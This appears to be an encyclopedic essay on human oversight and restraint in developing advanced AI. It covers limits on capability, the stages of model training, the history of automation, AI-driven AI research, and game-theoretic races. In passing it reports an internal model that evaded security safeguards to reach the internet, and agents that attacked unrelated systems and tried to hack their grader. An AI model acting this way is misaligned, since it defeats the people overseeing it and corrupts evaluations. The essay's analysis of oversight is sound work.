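# Human oversight and deliberate restraint in the development of advanced autonomous machines

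## What it would mean to limit a machine's capability

On 30 November 2026, the heads of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes limits on how far artificial intelligence (AI) may exceed people. The same day, Dario Amodei (2026), the head of rival company Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposes a legal speed limit on AI that improves AI.

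The difficulty behind both proposals is older than either company. People build machines to do what they themselves do too slowly, too weakly or too unreliably, which makes the machines hard for them to check. Someone who could check a calculating machine's every sum by hand, in time for the answer to matter, would hardly need the machine. One remedy is to keep a person in charge while the machine runs, and the other is to build it weaker, build it later or not build it at all. The evidence on whether either remedy works is scattered across arms treaties, cockpit experiments, accident reports, novels and company announcements, and much of the disagreement about it comes from people using the same few words to mean different things.

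### The basic terms

Capability means what a machine can do, whether or not anyone allows it to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, also includes in its glossary definition how well the machine does the task and under which conditions. The conditions matter because AI systems show a gap between their scores in tests before release and their performance in real work.

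An autonomous machine chooses and carries out steps towards a goal without a person approving each one. Autonomy and capability vary separately. A pocket calculator does long division better than any person but has no autonomy, while a robot vacuum cleaner has plenty of autonomy but can do little. AI agents, which are AI models connected to tools such as a web browser and given a goal to pursue, have been becoming more autonomous and more capable.

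Human oversight means people watching a machine's operation with the knowledge, time and power to correct or stop it. A person *in the loop* approves each action before the machine takes it. A person *on the loop* watches and steps in when needed, like a driving instructor with a second brake pedal. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) base their definition on monitoring and intervening, and they require that the overseer understand enough to see that something is wrong and have enough control to act on it. They write that an organisation creates an illusion of control when it makes someone responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so. Even an overseer with the means may show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite other evidence that it is wrong.

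Oversight can happen after a machine acts. In a hospital example from Gaube and colleagues, an AI tool marks suspected bleeding on head scans. A radiologist corrects the report on one patient, a system designer watches for a slow decline in accuracy over many patients, and a compliance officer can order retraining. Institutional design covers the rules, bodies and incentives that determine who may build or run a machine and who checks it. It includes how many minutes the radiologist gets per scan and whether the compliance officer answers to the department she inspects.

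Restraint is a decision not to build, train or release something that people could build and somebody wants. A moratorium is restraint for a limited time or until a stated condition is met.

### A smaller engine, a speed governor, a later launch

Suppose a government wants to stop cars from driving at 250 kilometres an hour. It can require a smaller engine that can't take the car past 120. This limits capability, because nothing the driver does with the pedals will get the car to 250. It can instead allow the big engine but require a speed governor, a device that cuts the power at 120. This limits permission, because the car is still capable of 250 and a mechanic could probably disable the governor in an afternoon. Or the government can allow the unrestricted car, but only from 2035. This limits the speed of arrival without making the car any slower.

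Until 2035, traffic looks much the same from the roadside under all three policies, which may be why people confuse them. The differences appear when somebody tampers with the car or when 2035 arrives.

In AI, the closest equivalent to limiting an engine's size is a cap on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett (2026) examines a regime in which states prohibit training above such a cap. But compute is only a proxy for capability, because developers learn to get more capability from the same amount of compute. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. Even at the slowest of those rates, a developer training at an unchanged cap three years from now would reach a level of capability that takes 27 times as much compute today. Governments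 therefore have to keep lowering the cap or restrict research that makes training more efficient, and Barnett's regime provides for both.

Limits on permission are far more common. Gideon Lichfield (2025), in *Why Both Sides Are Right—and Wrong—About A Moratorium on State AI Laws*, found that most of the AI laws that American states had passed or proposed restrict how people use AI, not how companies develop it. He compared restricting development to telling Ford what cars it can build, and restricting use to telling people how fast they can drive. Developers also add their own limits by training models to refuse dangerous requests and by filtering inputs and outputs. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, users can still sometimes get harmful output by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps, and safeguards are easier to remove from open-weight models, whose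 weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) anyone can download.

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested an agreement to cap the growth of AI capability at a certain rate per year. This would limit only speed, since growth could continue to any level. The company's 2026 proposal sets a maximum level of capability relative to people, but lets it rise as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. If that level rises every year, the proposal will be hard to distinguish from a limit on speed. Amodei's proposal also mixes categories, using a limit on permission to slow the arrival of new models. A developer could build a new model but, for a while, could not use it to build the next one.

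None of this involves switching off the AI that people already have. Luisa Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, notes that many listeners picture that when they hear "slow down AI", although developers could stop building anything more powerful tomorrow and leave today's chatbots running. According to Barnett, governments would need largely the same equipment whether they wanted to slow AI, steer it or halt it, because in each case they must be able to see who is training what. He makes an exception for governments that would accept much weaker assurance, such as those that would rely on lawsuits after the fact.

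### How developers make a frontier model, and where a person could stop it

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. Its developers set up a very large network of adjustable numbers, called weights, and use a training procedure to adjust them over an immense number of examples, rather than writing out rules for the model to follow. The work goes through stages that overlap in practice. A person could halt it at any stage, and what remains would vary a good deal depending on the stage.

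| Stage | What the developer does | What remains after a stop here |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing data | Collects, cleans and filters text, images and other material from across the internet | A dataset and no model |
| Pretraining | Runs tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, while the model learns to predict text | Before the start, nothing that anyone could copy; midway, a partly trained model |
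| Further training (post-training) | Refines the model with chosen examples and with rewards for good answers | A model with broad knowledge that is not yet a finished product |
| Use inside the company | Lets staff run the model, including for research on its successors | A finished model in storage, which insiders could run and thieves could steal |
| Release | Sells access over the internet, or publishes the weights | With paid access, a service the developer can shut down; with published weights, copies nobody can recall |
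| Updates after release | Monitors use, retrains, and connects the model to new tools | The model as it stood at the last update |

Barnett argues that the best point to stop is before pretraining, mostly because of the difference in size between training a model and running or storing it. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, which are hard to hide, while running the finished model takes a single cluster of a few chips. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable hard drive. A government could have every copy of a dangerous model deleted and still be unable to prove it to a rival. The rival would lack verification, a means of checking that another party keeps to an agreed limit.

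Barnett says that this sharp contrast between training and running reflects current methods, which are already changing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that recent gains had come increasingly from post-training and from giving models more computing time while they work on an answer. Halting pretraining would therefore not freeze capability, because developers could keep improving existing models in these ways.

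Outsiders most easily overlook a model's use inside the company, where problems can arise before any product goes on sale. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that the OpenAI model that got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access in 2026 was an internal one. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors that do the same in turn, would also take place during internal use. It is "full" when no person takes part. Amodei's proposed law would let regulators block training, internal use or release, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

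A common way to decide when to use these stopping points is to set a capability threshold, a measured level of ability at which a developer must add stricter safeguards or halt. OpenAI wants permission to pass the first such threshold to depend on monitorability, which is how well people or tools can tell what a model is doing and why.

### Three tests for a case of restraint

A carmaker might announce that, out of concern for the public, it will not build a car that can go 500 kilometres an hour. Whether this counts as restraint depends on questions the announcement leaves open, and the same questions apply to a weapons treaty or a delay at an AI company.

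Limiting a machine's capability is restraint only if the capability was feasible and somebody wanted it. A carmaker that limits a car's top speed gives up nothing if no tyre could survive a higher speed or no customer would pay for a faster car. The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, run by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the course of AI, collects cases in which somebody could have expected substantial value from a technology but chose not to pursue it. Its companion table, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, estimates that value where possible, giving a figure of one to ten trillion dollars a year by mid-century for geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. Feasibility is harder to establish for something that nobody built. Matthijs Maas, who surveyed dozens of candidate cases in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), warns against assuming that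 an abandoned technology could never have worked.

To judge whether a machine was deliberately limited, we need to know whether a decision stopped it or whether cost and technical failure did. Electric cars had as large a share of the American market as petrol cars in the 1900s, and Maas attributes their decline to buyers who found petrol engines more masculine and better suited to touring. The batteries of the time are an obvious rival explanation, and if they were the real cause, the case shows little about choice. Often both causes are present; Maas lists risk and cost together for the nuclear-powered aircraft. AI Impacts counts only cases where the worry was about harm that would not fall directly on the decision-maker, which is stricter than this question needs. A carmaker that drops a fast model for fear of lawsuits has still made a decision, and a legislature could create the same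 fear again. Even a mistaken belief about the law can have this effect. Maas reports that investors in England avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them.

A limit can be judged by how long it held and whether the activity moved elsewhere. Maas credits Japan's Tokugawa shoguns with a ban on firearms that lasted 250 years. England was less successful in restricting its industrial machinery, and *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) concludes that it failed to meaningfully slow the spread abroad. If the carmaker's engineers resign and build the 500-kilometre car for a competitor, the road is no safer, even though the firm has kept its word. It is too early to judge recent decisions, such as Anthropic's postponement of its next pretraining run until January at the earliest.

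### What each kind of evidence can show

"Could it have been limited?" is a question about something that did not happen, and no single kind of evidence answers it well.

Theory can show whether a limit is compatible with the incentives of the people who would have to keep it, given certain assumptions about what they want and know, but not whether those assumptions hold. Fiction records which limits people have imagined and which failures they feared, but it is not evidence that an off switch would work, because the writer decides the outcome.

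Past cases of restraint are the closest thing to direct proof that a technology can be limited, but they are hard to count. Maas thinks we undercount them because people remember failures of arms control better than technologies nobody built. A long list of candidates also overstates restraint, because it will include some technologies that were never any good. There are few careful studies. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws its lessons from geoengineering, nuclear power and medical trials that deliberately infect volunteers. AI may be unlike all of these. *Explosive growth from AI automation* points out that hardly any past technology could have raised output tenfold, and that the nearest parallels, early farming and the machines of the Industrial Revolution, offer no compelling evidence that regulation could have done more than delay them. Maas is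 more hopeful, but grants that several conditions that helped restraint in the past look weak or absent in AI, including a long development path with nothing to sell along the way.

Controlled experiments can isolate what makes a human overseer miss an error, because the experimenter planted the error. They reveal less about a bored professional in the third year of the job, or about machines more capable than the ones in the laboratory. Accident reports describe failures under real conditions, but they can't establish how often oversight fails, because investigators seldom record the many occasions when an overseer acted correctly.

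The conduct of AI developers shows what companies will give up while competitors are chasing them, provided that they really gave it up. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post from Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for the training run the company postponed, or will see the new one. The post still concludes that the schedule did change, which seems about right, because the company also disclosed a delay in its stock-market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

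Whether a limit on a machine's capability binds depends on details that are easy to leave out. Ana Maria Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, lists those missing from OpenAI's proposal: where the first limit would be set, who would check compliance, and what would happen to a company that broke it.

What people want or expect, which surveys measure, differs from what they can bring about. Rodriguez reports that two thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast, but the episode is about why it has not slowed down. Forecasts that a technology is unstoppable also call for caution, because according to Maas, many people once thought the same of technologies that governments and companies later delayed or abandoned.

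## Why people build machines that do what they cannot

Restraint is needed only for machines that people want, so it matters why they want them. One old explanation, the compensation thesis, is that humans are poorly equipped animals who build tools to make up for it. If this is right, the demand for more capable machines comes from the limits of the human body and mind, and no law will remove it. If people instead build machines mostly for money, war or prestige, governments can do more to reduce that demand, because they can change the incentives.

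### Tools as a remedy for weakness

In Plato's *Protagoras*, the visiting teacher Protagoras tells a fable about how humans got their skills. The gods ask two brothers, Epimetheus and Prometheus, to equip the animals for survival. Epimetheus wants to hand out the abilities alone and have his brother inspect the result. He gives strength to slow animals, speed to weak ones, and wings or burrows to small ones. When Prometheus comes to inspect, no abilities are left, and humans have no hide, hooves or weapons. Prometheus steals fire and craft from the gods and gives them to humans instead.

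The theft solves only part of the problem. Craft brings people food, clothes and houses, but when they gather in cities they wrong one another and scatter again, because they lack civic wisdom, which Zeus keeps in a citadel Prometheus could not enter. So Zeus sends them respect and justice. He orders his messenger to give these to everyone, unlike medical skill, which not everyone needs because one doctor can serve many people. Protagoras tells the fable to show that people can learn virtue. It isn't evidence about prehistory, but in Plato's version people could make things before they could govern themselves.

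The German philosopher Ernst Kapp tied tools more closely to the body. *Selections from Elements of a Philosophy of Technology* (2018), an English translation, opens with a passage in which he takes up a remark that art and science replace animal instinct in humans. The German original, *Grundlinien einer Philosophie der Technik* (1877), describes the forearm and clenched fist as a natural hammer. A stone fixed to a stick lengthens the arm and replaces the fist, and Kapp still recognises that shape in the largest steam hammer. He thought that people copy their organs without noticing and later learn about the organs from the copies, as scientists did when the camera helped them explain the eye.

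Kapp did not think humans deficient, though. In a commentary on the book, Hölting and colleagues point out that he saw the human being as the "ideal animal" and believed no tool could outdo the organ it was modelled on. His view therefore fits poorly with the compensation thesis and leaves little room for a machine that calculates better than its maker.

Another German philosopher, Arnold Gehlen (1957), states the thesis most fully in *Die Seele im technischen Zeitalter* ("The soul in the technological age"). According to DRZE's *Man as a deficient being*, philosophers had raised the idea repeatedly, but Gehlen was the first to build an account of human nature around it. Humans, he argues, have no specialised organs and few reliable instincts, so they fit no particular environment and have to alter whichever one they find. Some tools replace an organ that people lack, as a weapon replaces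 claws. Others strengthen an organ, as a microscope does, or save effort, as a cart does. An aircraft does all three, since it supplies the missing wings, outflies any bird and saves the passenger the effort of walking.

Gehlen borrows a sequence of three stages from the engineer Hermann Schmidt. A person working with a tool supplies both the strength and the thinking. A powered machine takes over the strength, and an automaton also takes over the thinking, so that it reaches the person's goal without help. In Gehlen's account, this includes the conscious steps of steering and checking. His simple example is a water heater with a thermostat, and in 1957 he already considered a self-driving car technically conceivable. If he is right, people would like to be rid of checking, as they would of other kinds of effort, and will hand it over to machines too.

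### Money, war and curiosity

One can stretch the compensation thesis to fit almost any machine. Brey (2000), in *Theories of Technology as Extension of Human Faculties*, lists things that copy no human ability, such as explosives, electromagnets and electric lights. He defends a weaker claim, that artefacts add to the means people have for carrying out their intentions. This is hard to disagree with, but it raises the question of what those intentions are and who holds them.

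People often build such machines for reasons that have little to do with weakness. A factory owner may install a machine because it costs less than wages, and an army may want a weapon because its enemy has one. *Technology as a Strategy of the Human?* (Pieper, 2024) contrasts technology as a strategy of humans towards nature with technology as a strategy of some humans over others. Even Gehlen thinks need is too narrow an explanation. He accepts the popular view that people seek power over nature, and adds that they are fascinated by things that move by themselves. He notes that inventors worked on perpetual motion machines for centuries, though none of them expected any practical benefit.

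The American army ordered ENIAC, an electronic computer, in 1943 to calculate firing tables, which tell gunners how to aim at a given range and in given weather. In *The ENIAC Story* (1961), Martin Weik of the army's ballistics laboratory wrote that a skilled person with a desk calculator needed about 20 hours to work out one 60-second shell trajectory. ENIAC took 30 seconds. People seem to have built it simply to compensate for their own slowness at arithmetic.

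People were just as slow at arithmetic a hundred years earlier, when the British government stopped funding Charles Babbage's mechanical calculating engine, so slowness can't explain why ENIAC appeared in the 1940s. It appeared then partly because engineers had electronic valves and partly because a country at war would pay for 18,000 of them. The war ended before the machine was ready, and its first big job was a calculation for the hydrogen bomb. The compensation thesis therefore accounts well for what ENIAC could do, but poorly for its timing, funding and use.

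The difference matters for restraint, which requires someone who can decide against building a machine. ENIAC had a contract, a budget and officers who could have turned it down. The industrialist Walther Rathenau, whom Gehlen quotes, believed instead that mechanisation grew up unnoticed and not from any free agreement, which would leave nobody to restrain it. A government can cancel a contract, and a treaty can change what an army wants, but neither makes people faster at arithmetic, so somebody will probably want the machine again.

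### Dividing the work with computers

Once electronic machines could calculate, engineers had to decide which parts of a job to give them. In 1951 the American psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air traffic control for the National Research Council that listed what people and machines each did better.

| People did better at | Machines did better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
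| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing large amounts of information for a long time and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Judgement | |

Fitts and his colleagues were careful to write "present-day machines", and machines can now do much of what is in the left-hand column. Computers took over long-term storage decades ago. Software that flags bleeding on a head scan perceives patterns, and language models draw general patterns from examples, which is inductive reasoning of a sort. People have kept judgement longest, perhaps partly because nobody agrees on how to score it. The psychologist Nehemiah Jordan objected in 1963 that such comparisons work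 against people from the start. He argued that once engineers can describe a human task precisely enough to compare it with a machine's, they can build a machine to do it and no longer need the person.

J. C. R. Licklider, an American psychologist who later funded much of early computer research, hoped that people and computers would work as partners. Before writing his 1960 paper *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, he tracked his own working hours and found that he spent about 85 per cent of his thinking time getting into a position to think. He spent hours calculating and plotting graphs, then saw what he needed to know in a few seconds. He wanted computers to do the plotting while people set the goals, framed the questions and judged the results. He didn't expect this partnership to last. Citing an air force estimate that machines might solve significant military problems alone by 1980, he suggested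 that it would be in use for about 15 years, but added that it could be 10 or 500.

Douglas Engelbart, who later invented the computer mouse, wrote the report *Augmenting Human Intellect* in 1962 while he was an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute. He treated a person and their language, tools, methods and training as one system, in which a change to any part affects how well the person can think. To illustrate this, he tied a pencil to a brick and tried to write with it. He argued that people who had only such clumsy tools would organise their thoughts differently, because writing a draft would rarely be worth the effort. He proposed that the researchers developing new computer aids should be the first to use them, so that each improvement would speed up the next.

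Under both schemes a person still decides what the work is for. Today a programmer can describe a goal to an AI agent in one sentence and leave the planning, coding and testing to it. The programmer then keeps only two of the jobs that Licklider reserved for people, which are setting the goal and judging the result.

### How the remedy weakens control

A machine that makes up for human slowness necessarily acts faster than the person in charge of it. Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in machines and animals), described the consequences in the journal *Science* in 1960.

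Wiener noted that a program that learns can come to play a game better than the person who wrote it, who then can't foresee its moves and has to judge it by what it does. But the machine acts quickly, and by the time people understand what it is doing, the damage may be beyond repair. Wiener compared this to a driver whose car hits a wall before he can react. People therefore have their last reliable chance to control the machine before it starts, when they give it its purpose, so they need to be sure it is the purpose they really want. He feared that a machine that learned war from games might sacrifice everything its owners cared about, including their survival, to win on points.

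One of the programs Wiener had in mind was a draughts player by Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, who replied in the same journal a few months later. Samuel wrote that a machine has no will and, unless it malfunctions, produces only what somebody put into it. He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own or follow from them by rules the programmer set.

Samuel may well have been right that machines have no will, but Wiener's argument does not depend on their having one. Intentions derived by rules from a badly chosen purpose can do as much harm as intentions of the machine's own. Samuel's reassurance also fitted his own program better than it fits current ones. His program learned by adjusting the importance of a few dozen features of the board, each of which he understood, whereas the developers of a frontier model can't tell what it will do by reading its weights.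 According to *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked systems unrelated to their task in July 2026 and tried to hack the "grader" that evaluated them. Nobody had asked them to do this, though they had presumably been given the aim of scoring well.

Samuel's view is more convincing as an account of who is to blame. Hölting and colleagues find a similar idea in Kapp, who attributed everything a machine achieves to its designer, and they suggest that this idea could be relevant to responsibility for automated systems.

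In 1790 Kant wrote that a watch never produces other watches, which was one of the ways he told machines from living things. In a 1965 article, I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes, imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that would far surpass anybody at every intellectual activity, including designing machines. It could therefore design a better machine than people can. That machine could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Engelbart's researchers would have sped up their own work by improving their tools, but Good's machines would make the improvements without human researchers.

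I. J. Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He also believed that human survival depended on building one soon, which is among the strongest versions of the idea that people build machines to compensate for their own limits.

The weak step is from "better" to "far behind", because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Suppose the first machine takes 12 months to design its successor, each successor is twice as good at designing, and each new step takes 1.5 times as much work as the one before. The second step then takes 12 × 1.5 ÷ 2 = 9 months and the third takes 6.75. In theory, any number of steps would fit within 12 ÷ (1 − 0.75) = 48 months. If each step takes three times as much work as the last, the intervals grow from 12 months to 18 and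 then 27, and there is no explosion. Nobody has shown which case is closer to the truth for AI.

Human checks also limit how quickly machines can improve. If staff spend three months checking each new machine before it starts work on the next, every step takes at least three months, however good the machines get. This delay makes checking valuable to people who fear an intelligence explosion, but it frustrates those who want faster progress.

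Keeping human checkers may not help much, as Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. Designers automate a job because they consider the operator unreliable, and then leave the same operator to watch the automation and take over when it fails. An operator who rarely runs a chemical plant by hand loses the skill to do so, but has to take over when something unusual has happened and the job needs more skill than normal. Bainbridge also cites research in which even motivated people could not pay effective attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened.

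Gehlen had been more optimistic about routine. He quotes the physiologist R. Wagner, who thought that habit frees the brain from everyday matters and keeps it available for rare and demanding ones. But in the control room Bainbridge describes, operators stayed able to handle rare problems by doing the everyday work themselves.

Bainbridge also argues that monitoring a computer's decisions can be an impossible task, even with practice. If the computer decides faster than a person, weighing more factors by more exact criteria, the person can't check its decisions as it makes them. He can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. But the designers brought in the computer because his judgement was not good enough, so he has little reason to trust himself when he and the computer disagree.

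She suggested that engineers keep automation but have operators run the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator. She also observed that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person, may need the most spending on training. This is good advice for a chemical plant, which people once ran by hand, but it is less useful for a machine whose job no person could ever do.

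### AI research and its slow humans

AI companies now have AI do part of their research on AI, because human researchers write code slowly, can work only part of the day and are hard to hire.

*Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (Goldstein, 2026) summarises figures that Anthropic published in June. AI wrote 80 per cent of the company's code, and in the second quarter of 2026 a typical engineer produced eight times as much code a day as two years before. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic produced all these numbers itself, and used its own models to rate how much of the research Claude led.

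OpenAI announced in September that, by its own measurements, it had an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities. Help Net Security, a trade publication, reported that a person had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the system completed successfully.

Amodei believes this is speeding up AI progress. He writes that since roughly the summer of 2026, AI has been advancing "drastically faster", mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation. Measurements from outside the companies show a less dramatic change. Epoch AI, a research institute that combines many test results into one index of capability, reported in September 2026 that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August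 2025 and its GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year. That is only slightly faster, although a change that began in the summer might not show up yet. The pace would also stay steady if AI's help only offset the growing difficulty of the problems, as it would in Good's series if ability and the work required both doubled at each step.

However, Anthropic says that the length of tasks models can complete alone has been doubling about every four months, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found nearly the same rate in May 2026. METR, an independent evaluator, had found a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025. METR also warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure lengths above 16 hours, the range the newest models have reached.

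AI can increase the amount of code written without a matching increase in results. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that it raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no corresponding rise in downloads, MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. In July, Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents on research itself, using unpublished questions from work for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to give a failure rate, but they suggest that the engineering was not the hard part.

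People who work with AI may also misjudge how much it helps them. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer on tasks where they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them 20 per cent faster. They used tools from early 2025, and today's are far better, so the slowdown is probably a poor guide to 2026. The misjudgement is harder to dismiss, and it is a reason to prefer measured output to staff impressions.

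Even if progress has not sped up, checking has become harder. An engineer who produces eight times as much code as in 2024 can't read it all as closely as before, unless reading has sped up as much as writing. Amodei has since proposed a waiting period before a new model is allowed to work on its successors, which would give reviewers more time. Having another AI do the review would be quicker, and it would bring AI research to the last of Gehlen's stages, in which the machine also does the checking.

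## Theoretical arguments on whether competitors can hold back

A company that takes three months to check each new AI model gives its competitors three months to overtake it. If one does, the company loses its lead and somebody has built the dangerous machine anyway. Many people conclude that restraint among competitors is futile. Some think nobody can change the course of technology, and others think the rewards for going first are too great.

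### Is technology unstoppable?

In *Do Machines Make History?* (1967), the American economist Robert Heilbroner argued that technology advances along a largely fixed path. Inventors in different places often arrive at the same device at about the same time, and they seldom skip a stage, since no society could have reached nuclear power before it had mastered electricity. Heilbroner held a mild version of technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society adapts to it. He thought technology shaped history most strongly in societies that had freed technical change but had not yet built institutions able to direct it, which implies that better institutions would weaken its influence.

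In *La Technique* (1954), the French sociologist Jacques Ellul wrote about the methods people adopt for their efficiency, from machine tools to advertising. He argued that once people can measure which of two methods works better, they no longer really choose between them, because anyone who picks the worse one loses to a competitor who uses the better one.

Langdon Winner, an American political theorist, traced the idea that technology is out of control through modern political thought in *Autonomous Technology* (1977). He later suggested that people sleepwalk through decisions about technology, which leaves open the possibility that they could decide more deliberately. The historian G. Pascal Zachary, in Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026), quotes Winner's complaint that scholars study how social groups shape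 technology while almost everyone else believes people can only struggle to keep up with it. Zachary finds the same belief in American politics today. Senator Bernie Sanders, for example, treats AI as a force from outside society and proposes adapting to it with a 32-hour work week and higher taxes on the rich.

The best evidence for determinism is probably the list in *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), in which William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas collected 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. For instance, Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone at the American patent office on the same day in 1876. If Bell had decided that the telephone was too dangerous, people would still have had telephones. But the list includes only things that somebody did invent, so we can't tell from it how many workable ideas everybody missed.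 It also doesn't rule out that Bell and Gray could both have held back if they had both seen a reason to.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a careful version of the deterministic view, which he called the technological completion conjecture. It holds that unless research effectively stops, people will eventually acquire every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. This could take ten years or ten thousand, so a person can accept the conjecture and still support a moratorium. Bostrom himself recommends slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, so that the protection arrives first.

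### Inventions that nobody looked for

Critics of determinism reply that technology is path dependent, meaning that where it ends up depends on where it started. Clancy, in *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, bases part of his case on the number of things inventors could try. New technologies often combine existing ones, and the number of possible combinations grows quickly as components are added. An inventor can choose five components from 100 in about 75 million ways, and from 110 in about 122 million. Inventors try only a small, haphazard share of these combinations. Whatever gets an early lead, often by accident, then attracts more money and engineers.

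In his Verfassungsblog essay, Maas gives two examples of technologies that may have been developed later than they could have been. People had been weaving for some five thousand years before anyone introduced the flying shuttle in 1733, though it apparently would have been easy to invent earlier. Neural networks, the basis of today's AI, may have been delayed by decades because early attention and funding went to a rival approach.

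Clancy only partly agrees with this. He argues that the range of useful technologies may be small, that the laws of nature are the same for everyone, and that human inventors, unlike evolution, can survey their options. He expects the timing, order and details of technologies to depend on accident and policy, but thinks the major ones will tend to appear in some form.

This reply is stronger for technologies nobody has thought of than for frontier AI. The space of possible inventions is vast, so a method that nobody is looking for can stay undiscovered. But several companies already use the methods behind frontier AI, and others can read about them. For AI, then, the harder problem is whether developers who know how to continue have reason to stop.

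### A game for two developers

Suppose two developers each decide whether to race or hold back, without knowing what the other will do. The numbers below show what one of them gets.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | 1 |

If its rival holds back, a developer gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If the rival races, the developer gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better in either case, and the rival has the same payoffs, so both race and get 1 each when they could have had 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Trust doesn't solve it, because a developer who is certain that its rival will hold back still gets more by racing.

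Now suppose racing is so dangerous that a lone racer can expect only 2. Let p be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back then yields 3p on average, and racing yields 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, so holding back is better whenever p is above one half. If p is 60 per cent, holding back yields 1.8 and racing 1.6. If p is 40 per cent, holding back yields 1.2 and racing 1.4. This is a coordination game, in which each developer wants to do what the other does, and a small change in trust can change the outcome.

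Verification helps in both games. In the coordination game, inspectors only have to reassure each side that the other is holding back. If their reports raise each side's confidence from 40 to 60 per cent, both have reason to stop. In the prisoner's dilemma, inspectors have to make cheating worse than restraint. Suppose they catch a lone racer with probability q, and the rival then races too, which reduces the cheat's payoff from 4 to 1. The average payoff from cheating is then 4 − 3q, which is less than the 3 from mutual restraint if q exceeds one third. Inspectors could miss six cheats in ten and still deter cheating, provided the rival would respond by racing.

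### How dangerous racing has to be

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the American research organisation RAND, shows when a race between two countries is a prisoner's dilemma and when it is a coordination game. Each country chooses a normal or an accelerated programme to build AI that can do most human mental work. The first to succeed receives a payoff of A and the other receives B. At equal speed each has an even chance of winning, but a country that stays at normal speed while its rival accelerates wins with a lower probability, x. If either accelerates, the added danger reduces both countries' payoffs by c. The race is a prisoner's dilemma when (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c, and a coordination game when it is smaller.

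If A is 10, B is 2 and x is one quarter, the dividing line is a cost of 2. When c is 1, a country that accelerates alone can expect 7, compared with 6 if both go slowly, so it accelerates. When c is 3, it can expect only 5 from accelerating alone, so it does better to stay slow as long as its rival does.

Mutual acceleration remains stable in this model however large c becomes, because both countries suffer the full harm as soon as one accelerates, and the other can't reduce it by going slowly. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the result could change if a second racer added to the danger, which seems likely in practice. In a version where the countries decide repeatedly, cooperation is easier while a breakthrough in any given round is unlikely, since the returns from ordinary progress count for more. By this reasoning, restraint would get harder as the goal comes closer, although Root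 (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also for RAND, finds that accumulating shared risks could create conditions for cooperation.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that people who want to race for superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks, already assume it is dangerous. They want their country to win because they believe the winner could overpower any other military. But a machine able to do that would threaten its own makers if they lost control of it, and rivals who saw it coming would have reason to attack before it was finished. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war. These arguments are a good answer to someone who wants to race for military dominance, but they have less force against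 a company that races for revenue or a government that thinks the chance of losing control is one in a thousand.

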